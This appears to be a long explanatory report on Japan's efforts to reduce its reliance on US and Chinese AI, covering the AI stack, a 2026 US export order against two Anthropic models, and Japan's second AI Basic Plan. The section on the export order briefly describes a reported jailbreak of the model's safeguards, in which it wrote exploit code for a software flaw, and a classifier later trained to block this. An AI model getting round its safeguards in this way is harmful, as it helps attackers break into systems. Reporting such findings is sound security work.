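# Japan's AI partnerships with India, France, Malaysia and others to reduce reliance on the United States and China

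## What Kyodo reported and where Japan depends on foreign AI

Since 2025, Japan has built AI partnerships with India, France, Malaysia and other countries through government talks, joint statements and memoranda. The news agency Kyodo described them as one policy in July 2026, in a report that the South China Morning Post ran as *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). According to Kyodo, Japan wants to rely less on the top American and Chinese AI firms and to promote its own companies abroad. Some partners are what diplomats call "like-minded countries", which broadly share Japan's outlook, and others are in the Global South, the developing and emerging countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

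Japan's talks with the countries on Kyodo's list were at different stages. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi had agreed in early July to deepen cooperation on data centres and semiconductors and to continue an AI dialogue that began in April. France had held one round of high-level talks with Japan, in Paris in June. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) summarised a 19 July version of the Kyodo story in *日媒刊文：在AI领域，日本政府想摆脱依赖中美* (2026). According to that version, five Japanese companies had gone to Paris, including the technology investor SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and officials were still arranging first meetings with Britain and Brazil. Malaysia's first meeting with Japan took place online on 16 July, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Meeting of the Japan-Malaysia AI Platform* (2026).

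Takaichi, of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, has led Japan since October 2025. Modi has led India since 2014 and heads a coalition led by his Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party.

Kyodo tied the policy to the American government's decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign users from the most advanced models of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant. The cutoff lasted nineteen days, according to Sahdev (2026) in *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*. Japan's government was already planning to favour home-grown AI under Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, to avoid overreliance on American and Chinese models, as Digital Watch reported in *Japan pushes domestic AI to boost national security*. Officials now speak of "open AI sovereignty", which means being able to choose AI and keep it running without relying too heavily on one country or company, while staying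 open to foreign partners.

Japan can expand its AI business abroad without reducing its reliance on foreign AI. A Japanese firm that sells a service in Kuala Lumpur earns money for Japan even if the service runs on American chips and an American model. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs joins the two purposes in a single sentence on its *AI Diplomacy* page, about building a trustworthy AI "ecosystem" with partners and expanding Japan's AI business worldwide. How much reliance a partnership could remove depends on where Japan relies on foreign AI.

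### The AI stack, seen from a city office

An AI service needs electricity and data centres, chips, cloud services, a model, data and an application, which together make up the AI stack. In their July statement, Japan and India agreed to look jointly for weak points across the whole stack, according to *AI協力に関する日印共同声明（概要）*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

In April 2023, Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo, became the first Japanese local government to try out ChatGPT across its departments. Suppose, for example, that a resident writes to ask which child allowance she can claim, and a clerk has a chatbot draft the reply. The clerk types into an application, which fetches the city's rules on allowances (the data) and sends them with the question to a model. The model is a very large set of numbers that turns the text it receives into a likely continuation, word by word.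 It runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centre, which draws power from the grid. The city's supplier rents time on those chips. The chatbot needs all of these layers, so if any one fails, the clerk has to write the reply without it.

Japan's Cabinet wants many more offices to work this way. It argued in its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) that local governments have to keep services going despite a shrinking population and rising maintenance costs, and that AI can help.

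**Electricity and data centres.** A data centre may well be in Japan, near Tokyo or Osaka, but Japan produces only about 15 per cent of the energy it uses and imports the rest, mostly as oil, gas and coal. Much of that fuel comes from Australia, the Gulf states and South-East Asia, so Japan does depend on other countries for energy, but not mainly on the United States or China.

Japan relies almost entirely on foreign companies for AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that run large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. CoinGeek reported in *Japan seeks AI alliances with five Central Asian nations* that Japanese chipmakers have been unable to match the scale of TSMC or of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, despite government support. Even for Japan's flagship public project, the successor to its best-known supercomputer, Fugaku, the state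 research institute Riken chose Nvidia to design the accelerators that do most of the AI computation, and Fujitsu to design the central processors.

Japan is strong in other parts of the chip industry. Its companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits onto them, and Tokyo Electron is among the largest makers of chip-making machines. TSMC could not easily replace these suppliers. The Japanese government calls this strategic indispensability. It gives Japan bargaining power but not strategic autonomy, which is the ability to keep essential functions going when a foreign supplier or government cuts off supply. If foreign processors stopped arriving, Japan's strength in wafers would not keep Yokosuka's chatbot running. Rapidus, a state-backed company in Hokkaido, plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. That would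 bring some manufacturing to Japan, but customers would still need chip designs and the accompanying software, which are the basis of Nvidia's lead.

The clearest evidence that Japan depends on foreign cloud services is the government's own purchasing. Japan has required its roughly 1,700 municipalities to move core systems, such as the resident register, local tax and child allowances, to standard software, and it encourages them to run that software on a shared Government Cloud. The Digital Agency, which manages the scheme, approved Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers. In November 2023 it added one Japanese company, Sakura Internet, on condition that Sakura met the remaining technical requirements by March 2026. An American company may therefore host residents' records as well as the chatbot that drafts their letters.

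Keeping the servers in Japan solves only part of this. It shortens delays and brings the operator under Japanese law, but the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored.

**Models.** ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are all American, and the Japanese government is also a customer for American AI. In October 2025 the Digital Agency announced that it would offer OpenAI's technology to civil servants through Gennai, its in-house AI platform. Japanese alternatives include tsuzumi, from the telecoms group NTT, and PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, both trained from scratch. They are much smaller than the leading American systems, and their makers promote their good Japanese, low running costs and the option of keeping data in-house.

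In a September 2025 lecture, *AIの現状と課題* ("The state of AI and its problems"), Watanabe (2025) attributed Japan's lag at this layer to too little investment, too few specialists, poor choices about which research to fund, a shortage of training data and Japanese caution, among other things. Watanabe expected Japan to struggle wherever size decides the contest, and saw better chances in small but capable models, models suited to a region's language and customs, and AI for particular industries. Shiono, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学* ("The geoeconomics of the race to develop generative AI"), argue that AI becomes national power only when a country combines it with money, talent, computing resources and institutions. Partners can provide Japan with some of these, such as India's engineers, but none on Kyodo's list can offer capital or computing power on the American scale.

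By November 2026, the Japanese government was preparing to declare that it wanted Japan to rank behind only the United States and China in AI, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), on the news site Nippon.com.

**Data and applications.** Japan is in a stronger position here. The Cabinet counts high-quality data from industry, healthcare and research among the country's strengths, and Japanese contractors build much of the software that offices use. But according to Watanabe's lecture, organisations in Japan employ few IT specialists of their own and commission most of their software from outside. A city that buys a chatbot from a Japanese contractor may therefore have no one on staff who could replace the underlying American model.

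### Low use today, more reliance tomorrow

Japan depends on foreign AI but does not yet use much AI. CoinGeek cited survey figures from 2024 in which 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 69 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. The figures are surely too low by now, but they suggest that much of Japan's exposure to foreign AI is still to come.

The Cabinet's plan treats low use of AI as a problem in its own right. The Cabinet wrote that AI was "not yet actively used in daily life and work" and that investment trailed that of both the major economies and some smaller ones, by a margin that grew every year. It wants to get people using AI first, so that the experience and data they accumulate can support Japanese AI development. Watanabe similarly argued that use produces data and that some of today's users will become developers.

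It might work. But an office that wants a capable AI assistant this year will often buy an American one, then build its data and habits around that product. Unless Japanese models improve quickly enough to win some of these new customers, a successful campaign to increase AI use will deepen the reliance that the partnerships are meant to reduce.

### The digital deficit

Another measure of Japan's dependence is its "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from selling them. Economists calculate it by adding several lines of the balance of payments, chiefly computer and information services, copyright fees, and a category that includes online advertising. By the usual definition, the deficit was about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, roughly three times the level of a decade earlier.

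Kugo (久後) (2026), in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, a study for the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, found that the deficit widened markedly in the early 2020s but has lately begun to level off, partly because Japan is earning more from exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. But Japan's overall services deficit, which also includes travel and transport, widened again in 2025, according to *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向*, a chapter of the trade white paper from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

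Japan can afford these bills. Its current account, the broadest measure of its dealings with the rest of the world, showed a record surplus of 32.2 trillion yen in 2025, largely because of income from investments abroad. The case for shrinking the digital deficit is more about who benefits as the industry grows. The Cabinet's plan lists "correcting digital deficits" as one reason for sending Japanese AI companies overseas, including into the Global South, which is the source of the second purpose in Kyodo's report.

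The deficit is a poor measure of Japan's dependence on foreign AI. It combines AI with streaming subscriptions and search advertisements. It can also shrink without any drop in reliance if Japanese firms export more while Japanese offices keep renting the same American models. And it excludes anything Japan gets for free, including most of what its AI developers take from China.

### China: free models and scarce materials

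Chinese companies supply little of the cloud computing or chatbot software that Japanese government offices use. In February 2025 Japan's data-protection authority warned users that the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek stores their data on servers in China, where Chinese law applies. Japanese developers do use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. They train these models further on Japanese text and tasks, building on the expensive initial training that the Chinese company has already paid for.

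Several Japanese models of 2025 and 2026 came about this way:

- CyberAgent, an internet advertising and games company, released a Japanese reasoning model in January 2025. It had taken a model that DeepSeek had itself built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese group Alibaba, so two Chinese developers stand behind it.
- ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, published a Japanese version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the same month.
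- ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecoms company KDDI, released a reasoning model based on Qwen in May 2025.
- Rakuten, the online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with support from GENIAC, METI's programme of help for Japanese model developers. The configuration file that came with the model identified its architecture as DeepSeek's V3.

The Rakuten case is awkward for Tokyo because public money for domestic AI went into a model with Chinese foundations. Beijing cannot switch off a model stored on a server in Osaka, so the kind of cut-off that hit Anthropic's foreign users in June could not happen here. Japanese developers can also use a different foundation, as ELYZA did earlier when it built on Llama, from the American company Meta. The greater risks are that a Chinese company may decide not to publish its next version, and that later training may not remove political slants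 or security flaws the model absorbed in its original training. A Japanese developer who only adapts other people's models also gets little practice in training one from the start.

Japan's dependence is harder to reduce in hardware, where China supplies key materials. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some specialised chips. It also supplies more than half of Japan's rare earths and almost all of its heavy rare earths, which are used in the strong magnets in hard drives and robot motors. The Cabinet has made "physical AI" a priority, meaning robots and other machines that act in the real world, and these require large numbers of magnets.

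China has shown that it will use this position. In November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could amount to a threat to Japan's survival, the legal condition under which Japan may use force alongside an ally. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. China then advised its citizens against travelling to Japan, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces.

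## The American order that cut off foreign users of two Claude models

Five months after China's January export ban targeting Japan, the United States, Japan's ally, ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable AI models. Japanese users lost access along with everyone else. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving goods, software or technology to foreigners. Kyodo linked it to Japan's search for AI partners, but Japan had set up its dialogues with India, France and Malaysia before the order.

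### Three days from launch to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because this skill can help criminals break into a bank's systems as well as help the bank repair them, Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

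On 9 June the company released two successors based on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of Glasswing members. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards that passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* ("Why did the US government halt frontier AI?"), a paper from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo (新田 and 田邉, 2026), reconstructs the next few days from American press reports. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that users might be able to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take the models down. Anthropic tried to negotiate but failed, and a few hours later it received a letter from the Commerce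 Department.

The order was what lawyers call an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but reporters soon saw copies.

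Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on a 2018 law that lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Other experts doubted that the law applied. Foreign customers send requests to Anthropic's models over the internet rather than receiving copies, and American export rules do not normally cover that kind of remote access.

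### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An ordinary account has an email address and a means of payment, but no proof of citizenship. Blocking internet addresses in Japan would have cut off a bank in Tokyo, but not a Japanese engineer at a company in California. US law treats giving controlled technology to that engineer as an export.

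Business customers made the problem harder because many build Claude into their own software, so one corporate account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company's internal tools and automated agents could unintentionally pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Facing an order that took effect immediately and Lutnick's threat of criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

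Anthropic's other models kept running. A Japanese company that used Opus 4.8 could keep using it, and one that had moved to Fable 5 could go back to a model it had used a few days earlier. Organisations that needed Mythos for cyber defence had more to lose.

### Washington's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick justified the order by writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. This reason had nothing to do with Japan, but Japanese users lost access too because the order made no exception for allies.

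Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic supported government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process that was set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

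Anthropic later published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular capability from China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results.

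A senior administration official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Some outsiders, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune). Others saw the order as a continuation of a dispute from earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them.

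新田 and 田邉 could not tell whether the order was a security decision or political retaliation, and they acknowledged that the government might have information it had not made public. That uncertainty is a problem for Japanese customers. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet Washington stopped the model three days afterwards. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

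### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

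Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

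Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging went to Opus 4.8 instead. Users in Japan therefore got back a slightly more restricted product, and their government had no part in negotiating the terms.

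A second report, *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* ("The limits of AI regulation shown by the return of Fable 5") by 田邉 and 新田 (2026), suggests that commercial pressure may have helped end the ban. Chinese models were catching up quickly, and a long suspension would have cost American companies sales. This offers foreign customers some reassurance, since a cutoff also hurts the United States, but only as long as American companies have a close competitor.

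### Japanese banks and their American suppliers

Japan had spent much of the spring trying to get Mythos. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations, notably American technology companies. On 12 May officials of Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met Bessent in Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request for access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for financial services, met him separately. The same day she said that allies should respond together to AI-related cyber threats, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), and announced a working group of banks, IT companies and public authorities.

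Bessent promised access within two weeks, but it had not come by 29 May. Katayama remarked that two weeks "sometimes turns into four weeks", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told her that day that the company would open GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to certain Japanese financial institutions, in coordination with the US government. Katayama said that until then Japan had had no access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models.

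Anthropic followed on 2 June, when it gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). They had access for ten days before the order of 12 June. Japan's access thus depended on the US government's goodwill well before the order, as the negotiations in May had made plain to those involved.

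Katayama's response to the suspension was mild. She said on 16 June that an interruption was "not necessarily a major issue" because the Japanese side was still setting up its testing environment, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. She was more worried that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been released at all, because three days might have been enough to increase the danger of attacks. She also wanted an explanation from Washington, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). If the United States was going to decide who learned what about these models, she wanted Japan to get the best treatment available.

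On 24 June Google agreed to give Japan's three megabanks access to CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs software flaws. Katayama liked that Google has data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send their source code abroad. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of that day, she said the banks could now compare three companies' products, and she expected Mythos back soon because Bessent had told her so. Having several suppliers protects a bank against an order directed at one of them, as in June, but because all three companies are American, it does not protect against a rule that covers American frontier models in general.

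It is less clear when Japanese organisations regained access to Mythos. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore it to Glasswing members abroad. The next day the company announced that access to both models had resumed, but it did not name the countries or organisations that could use Mythos again. Neither Katayama nor the banks appear to have given a date.

The Daiwa researchers 新田 and 田邉 took the episode more seriously than the minister did. They wrote that the shutdown had forced banks to rethink procedures they were only halfway through introducing. They advised companies to cover political cutoffs in their emergency plans, prepare a replacement for each model they use, and consider running sensitive work on machines they control. The Japanese government's 2025 plan put much of its emphasis on robots and industrial data, where Japan has strengths, but the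 researchers thought the government should reconsider how to develop or secure frontier models.

By 27 June the Japanese company Sakana AI had launched a model that it presented as an alternative to the suspended Claude models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Sakana is unlikely to have built the model from nothing in two weeks. More probably, it was already developing the model and the order came at a good time to sell it.

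### Did the order cause Japan's outreach?

Much the same seems to be true of Japan's diplomacy. The table puts the main steps beside the events at Anthropic.

| Date | Japan's partnerships and plans | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Japan and India launch an AI cooperation initiative | |
| January 2026 | Japan and India agree to hold a regular AI dialogue | |
| 1 April | Japan and France agree to hold AI talks | |
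| 7 April | | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 10 June | Japan and Malaysia create their AI platform | |
| 12 June | | The Commerce Department issues its order |
| 30 June | | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 2 July | Japan and India issue a joint statement on AI | |
| 14 July | Japan adopts its second AI plan | |

Japan's talks with India, France and Malaysia began before the order, so it cannot have prompted them. The Indian and French dialogues also began before the excitement over Mythos. Japan wanted AI of its own even earlier, as the plans under Takaichi's predecessor show.

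The order may well have influenced the statement with India, which includes wording on trusted access to AI, and the Cabinet's second plan, adopted a month after the shutdown. But the subject would have fit naturally in both anyway, and officials usually begin drafting such texts weeks before leaders approve them, so the timing alone proves little. The order probably did more to change how people talked about the policy. In the spring, a warning that Washington might cut off an ally's AI would have sounded far-fetched, but by July Kyodo could cite a case.

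The order also gave other governments a reason to listen to Japan, which was offering partnerships to countries that had just lost the same two models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode should encourage investment in British industry.

### Who will get the next models?

On 17 June, 新田 and 田邉 thought a one-off measure against Anthropic was the most likely outcome. They also described the possibility that Washington would vet the release of powerful models from every American developer. Washington moved some way towards this before the end of June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. No export licence was involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not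 ideal.

Trump had already signed an executive order that month creating a voluntary scheme for such cases. Developers can offer the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Much then depends for Japan on whether and how soon its banks and ministries count as trusted, which helps explain why Katayama put so much effort into her relationship with Bessent.

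AI companies could also restrict access themselves. In April, Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public because of the danger of misuse. If a developer withheld a later model from all customers, Americans would go without it too, and a place on Washington's list of trusted partners would not help a Japanese bank get access.

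## Japan's AI plan and its aim of open AI sovereignty

On 14 July 2026, two weeks after Washington lifted its order, Takaichi's Cabinet adopted Japan's second AI Basic Plan. The plan guides ministries in supporting Japanese AI and looking for partners abroad, and it made open AI sovereignty a national aim for the first time. The Cabinet wants Japan to be able to switch suppliers and sell things other countries need, without having to build everything itself.

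### The AI Act and its two plans

Article 18 of Japan's AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), which parliament passed in May 2025, requires the government to write a basic AI plan. An AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet under the prime minister, checks how ministries carry it out. The act promotes AI research, development and use, and is much less strict than the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 provides for guidelines and Article 16 lets the government study harmful cases, but the act sets no fines for companies that ignore the guidelines.

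Japan's Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and expected to revise it about once a year. The second came less than seven months later. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the early revision to rapid innovation, including the launch of Claude Mythos. The Cabinet itself attributed the revision to the spread of "agentic AI", systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

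Both plans assign each measure to particular ministries, but hardly any have a set funding amount or deadline. The money comes through annual budgets.

### How the wording on dependence changed

The Cabinet published a draft of the second plan on 19 June, a week into the suspension of Anthropic's models. The official English translations of the three texts show how the wording on foreign suppliers changed.

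| | First plan, 23 December 2025 | Draft, 19 June 2026 | Second plan, 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Japan's "autonomy and indispensability" | Open "AI sovereignty" | Open "AI sovereignty" |
| Reliance on others | Do research at home, "not solely relying on other countries" | Avoid excessive dependence on any country or company | The same, for example by managing several models together |
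| What should become more autonomous | Japan's capacity to research, develop and run AI | Computing, data platforms and applications in government, defence and critical infrastructure | The same, plus models, and the whole AI ecosystem "from minerals to software" |

In December, the phrase about other countries appeared in a sentence about training engineers, who would gain practical skills if Japan did its own research. By June, the Cabinet was writing about supply, saying that Japan had to be able to choose AI and keep using it "whenever necessary". Takaichi had expressed the underlying worry before the American order, warning in early May against "excessive dependence on a single country for critical goods", according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Evolve Cooperation for Free, Open Indo-Pacific* (2026). She was talking about China and rare earths, and the Cabinet's AI plan applied much the same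 idea to software.

The additions between June and July look more like a response to events. Japan's Cabinet had left AI models out of the draft's list of things that should become more autonomous, although they are among Japan's weakest points, but the final text includes them. The reference to minerals was added after China put 20 more Japanese companies and organisations on its export-control list on 29 June, a listing reporters noted in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). There is no direct evidence of why officials made either change.

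In December, the Cabinet gave the digital deficit as one reason for sending companies abroad. The second plan does not mention the deficit and justifies going abroad more as a way to make other countries need Japan.

### Autonomy: being able to switch

The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) applies strategic autonomy to "each layer of the AI ecosystem", from computing and data to models and applications. At each layer, Japan should avoid excessive dependence and be able to keep operating.

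If a ministry's software can send letters from the public to any of three AI models for summarising, the ministry can lose one model and still get summaries, though perhaps worse ones. This works only if the models do not all fail together, as the banks' three American tools might under a single order from Washington. The ministry also has to rehearse the switch, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and an AI agent that takes many steps can fail at steps that worked with the old model.

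A guideline for government buyers, in force since 1 September 2026, puts some of this into practice. The Digital Agency's checklist treats the ability to replace a model later as a basic requirement, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, a column on an AI vendor's website. Buyers who follow the checklist will at least ask about switching models before they sign a contract.

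Having its own testers also helps a government judge which replacement model is good enough. Without them, it has to rely largely on developers' claims when choosing between foreign models. Japan's first plan promised to roughly double the staff of its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and used the British institute, with about 200 people, as its benchmark. The second plan calls for recruiting more technical experts.

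The Cabinet put government, defence and critical infrastructure first, so retailers may go on renting any AI they choose. That is a sensible limit, since a power company's control room needs a backup more than a shop does. The larger weakness is that the plan does not define "excessive" dependence. It sets no maximum share for any supplier and no date by which a ministry must be able to switch. The Cabinet promises "appropriate benchmarks" for monitoring, but until it publishes them, nobody can say whether Japan's dependence has fallen enough.

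### Indispensability: being hard to replace

The Cabinet wants Japan to become more indispensable in semiconductors, data centres, communications, equipment and materials. It also hopes to make the data that Japanese workplaces produce a new strength. For example, a factory can record how an experienced welder corrects a bad seam, and a developer can train a robot on the recordings. American companies cannot collect such recordings from the internet the way they collected text.

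The plan directs this data towards two kinds of product. The first is "vertical AI", which is built for a particular field. In July the government named 19 such fields for support, from drug development to police work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026). The second is physical AI, the robots and machines that the Cabinet had already made a priority. At a July event described by GENIAC (2026), METI's support programme for AI developers, industry minister Ryosei Akazawa argued that Japan's ageing society, frequent disasters and dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant give it an advantage, because they produce data that few other countries have.

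This is plausible for Fukushima but less so for ordinary factories, because China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year and can collect data from them. Japanese companies would also have to share the data they record, which many regard as a trade secret. Both plans call for protecting trade secrets and for more sharing between organisations, and these two aims will often conflict.

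It is also hard for a country to use its indispensability as leverage without losing it. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese suppliers. The chipmakers kept their factories running, and the South Korean government spent heavily on finding other sources. Japan's strength in chip materials is probably more useful as a reason for other countries to stay on good terms with it than as a threat.

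### Why the Cabinet calls it open

The Cabinet describes a "division of roles" with like-minded countries. It wants foreign researchers to come to Japan, different countries' models to work together, and open-weight models to be included. The alternative would be for Japan to build its own AI processors, cloud services and frontier models all at once, competing with much larger companies while Japanese users made do with worse AI.

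The plan's cybersecurity measures show that Japan is far from self-sufficient in AI. The Cabinet wants ministries to search critical government systems for flaws using "highly capable frontier AI", and to cooperate more with foreign agencies and AI developers. For now, the ministries will probably use American models, as the banks did. These models would have to read the ministries' software to find flaws in it, so the measure could increase Japan's reliance on American AI in some of its most sensitive systems. The Cabinet evidently thinks that leaving the flaws for attackers to find would be worse, and it may well be right.

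Two days after the government adopted the plan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, an American supplier, on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and on running AI in the equipment that connects phones to them.

### A Japanese model on Nvidia chips

Japan's largest domestic measure is a foundation model for robots. In December 2025 the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen on it over five years, including around 300 billion in the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development*. On 30 June 2026 METI chose the developers and set the aid at 387.3 billion yen, Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) reported. Asia Times reported that this amount, about 2.4 billion dollars, was the subsidy for the current fiscal year, and that the five-year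 total was about 1 trillion yen. The first year's aid is thus nearly 30 per cent larger than planned, and the remaining 600 billion yen or so depends on later budgets.

Most of the work falls to Noetra, a new company with 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It employs engineers on loan from these companies and from Preferred Networks, among others. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology does the more exploratory research with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. METI calls the whole project FRONTia.

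Noetra set out its timetable in NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026):

- **From fiscal 2026** (the year ending in March 2027): a reasoning model with good Japanese, released in stages.
- **By fiscal 2028:** a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- **Around fiscal 2030:** a model that understands space and physical properties well enough for work in the real world.

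Noetra is not trying to compete with OpenAI and other makers of advanced general-purpose models, according to Asia Times. If it succeeds, Japanese robot makers would therefore have a domestic option, but it would not replace Fable 5 or ChatGPT in an office. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI expert panel, acknowledged at the July event that Japan still struggled to compete with the most advanced models. He called physical AI a contest that Japan must not lose.

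The computing for the model will be done in Japan, but on American chips. The consultancy IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) summed up the arrangement as "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip supplier, Nvidia, said at the launch that "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital". Noetra is to start on machines run by Japanese providers, then build a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Verdict put the centre's capacity at 140 megawatts, enough to train models with trillions of parameters.

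The phrase is fair, but owning chips differs from renting a model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but processors already in a Japanese data centre would keep working after an export ban. The ban would affect Noetra later, when it needed spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips. With the project, a cutoff would cause harm over several years instead of overnight, which is a real gain for a hospital or a factory. However, Noetra will not have its own centre until 2028.

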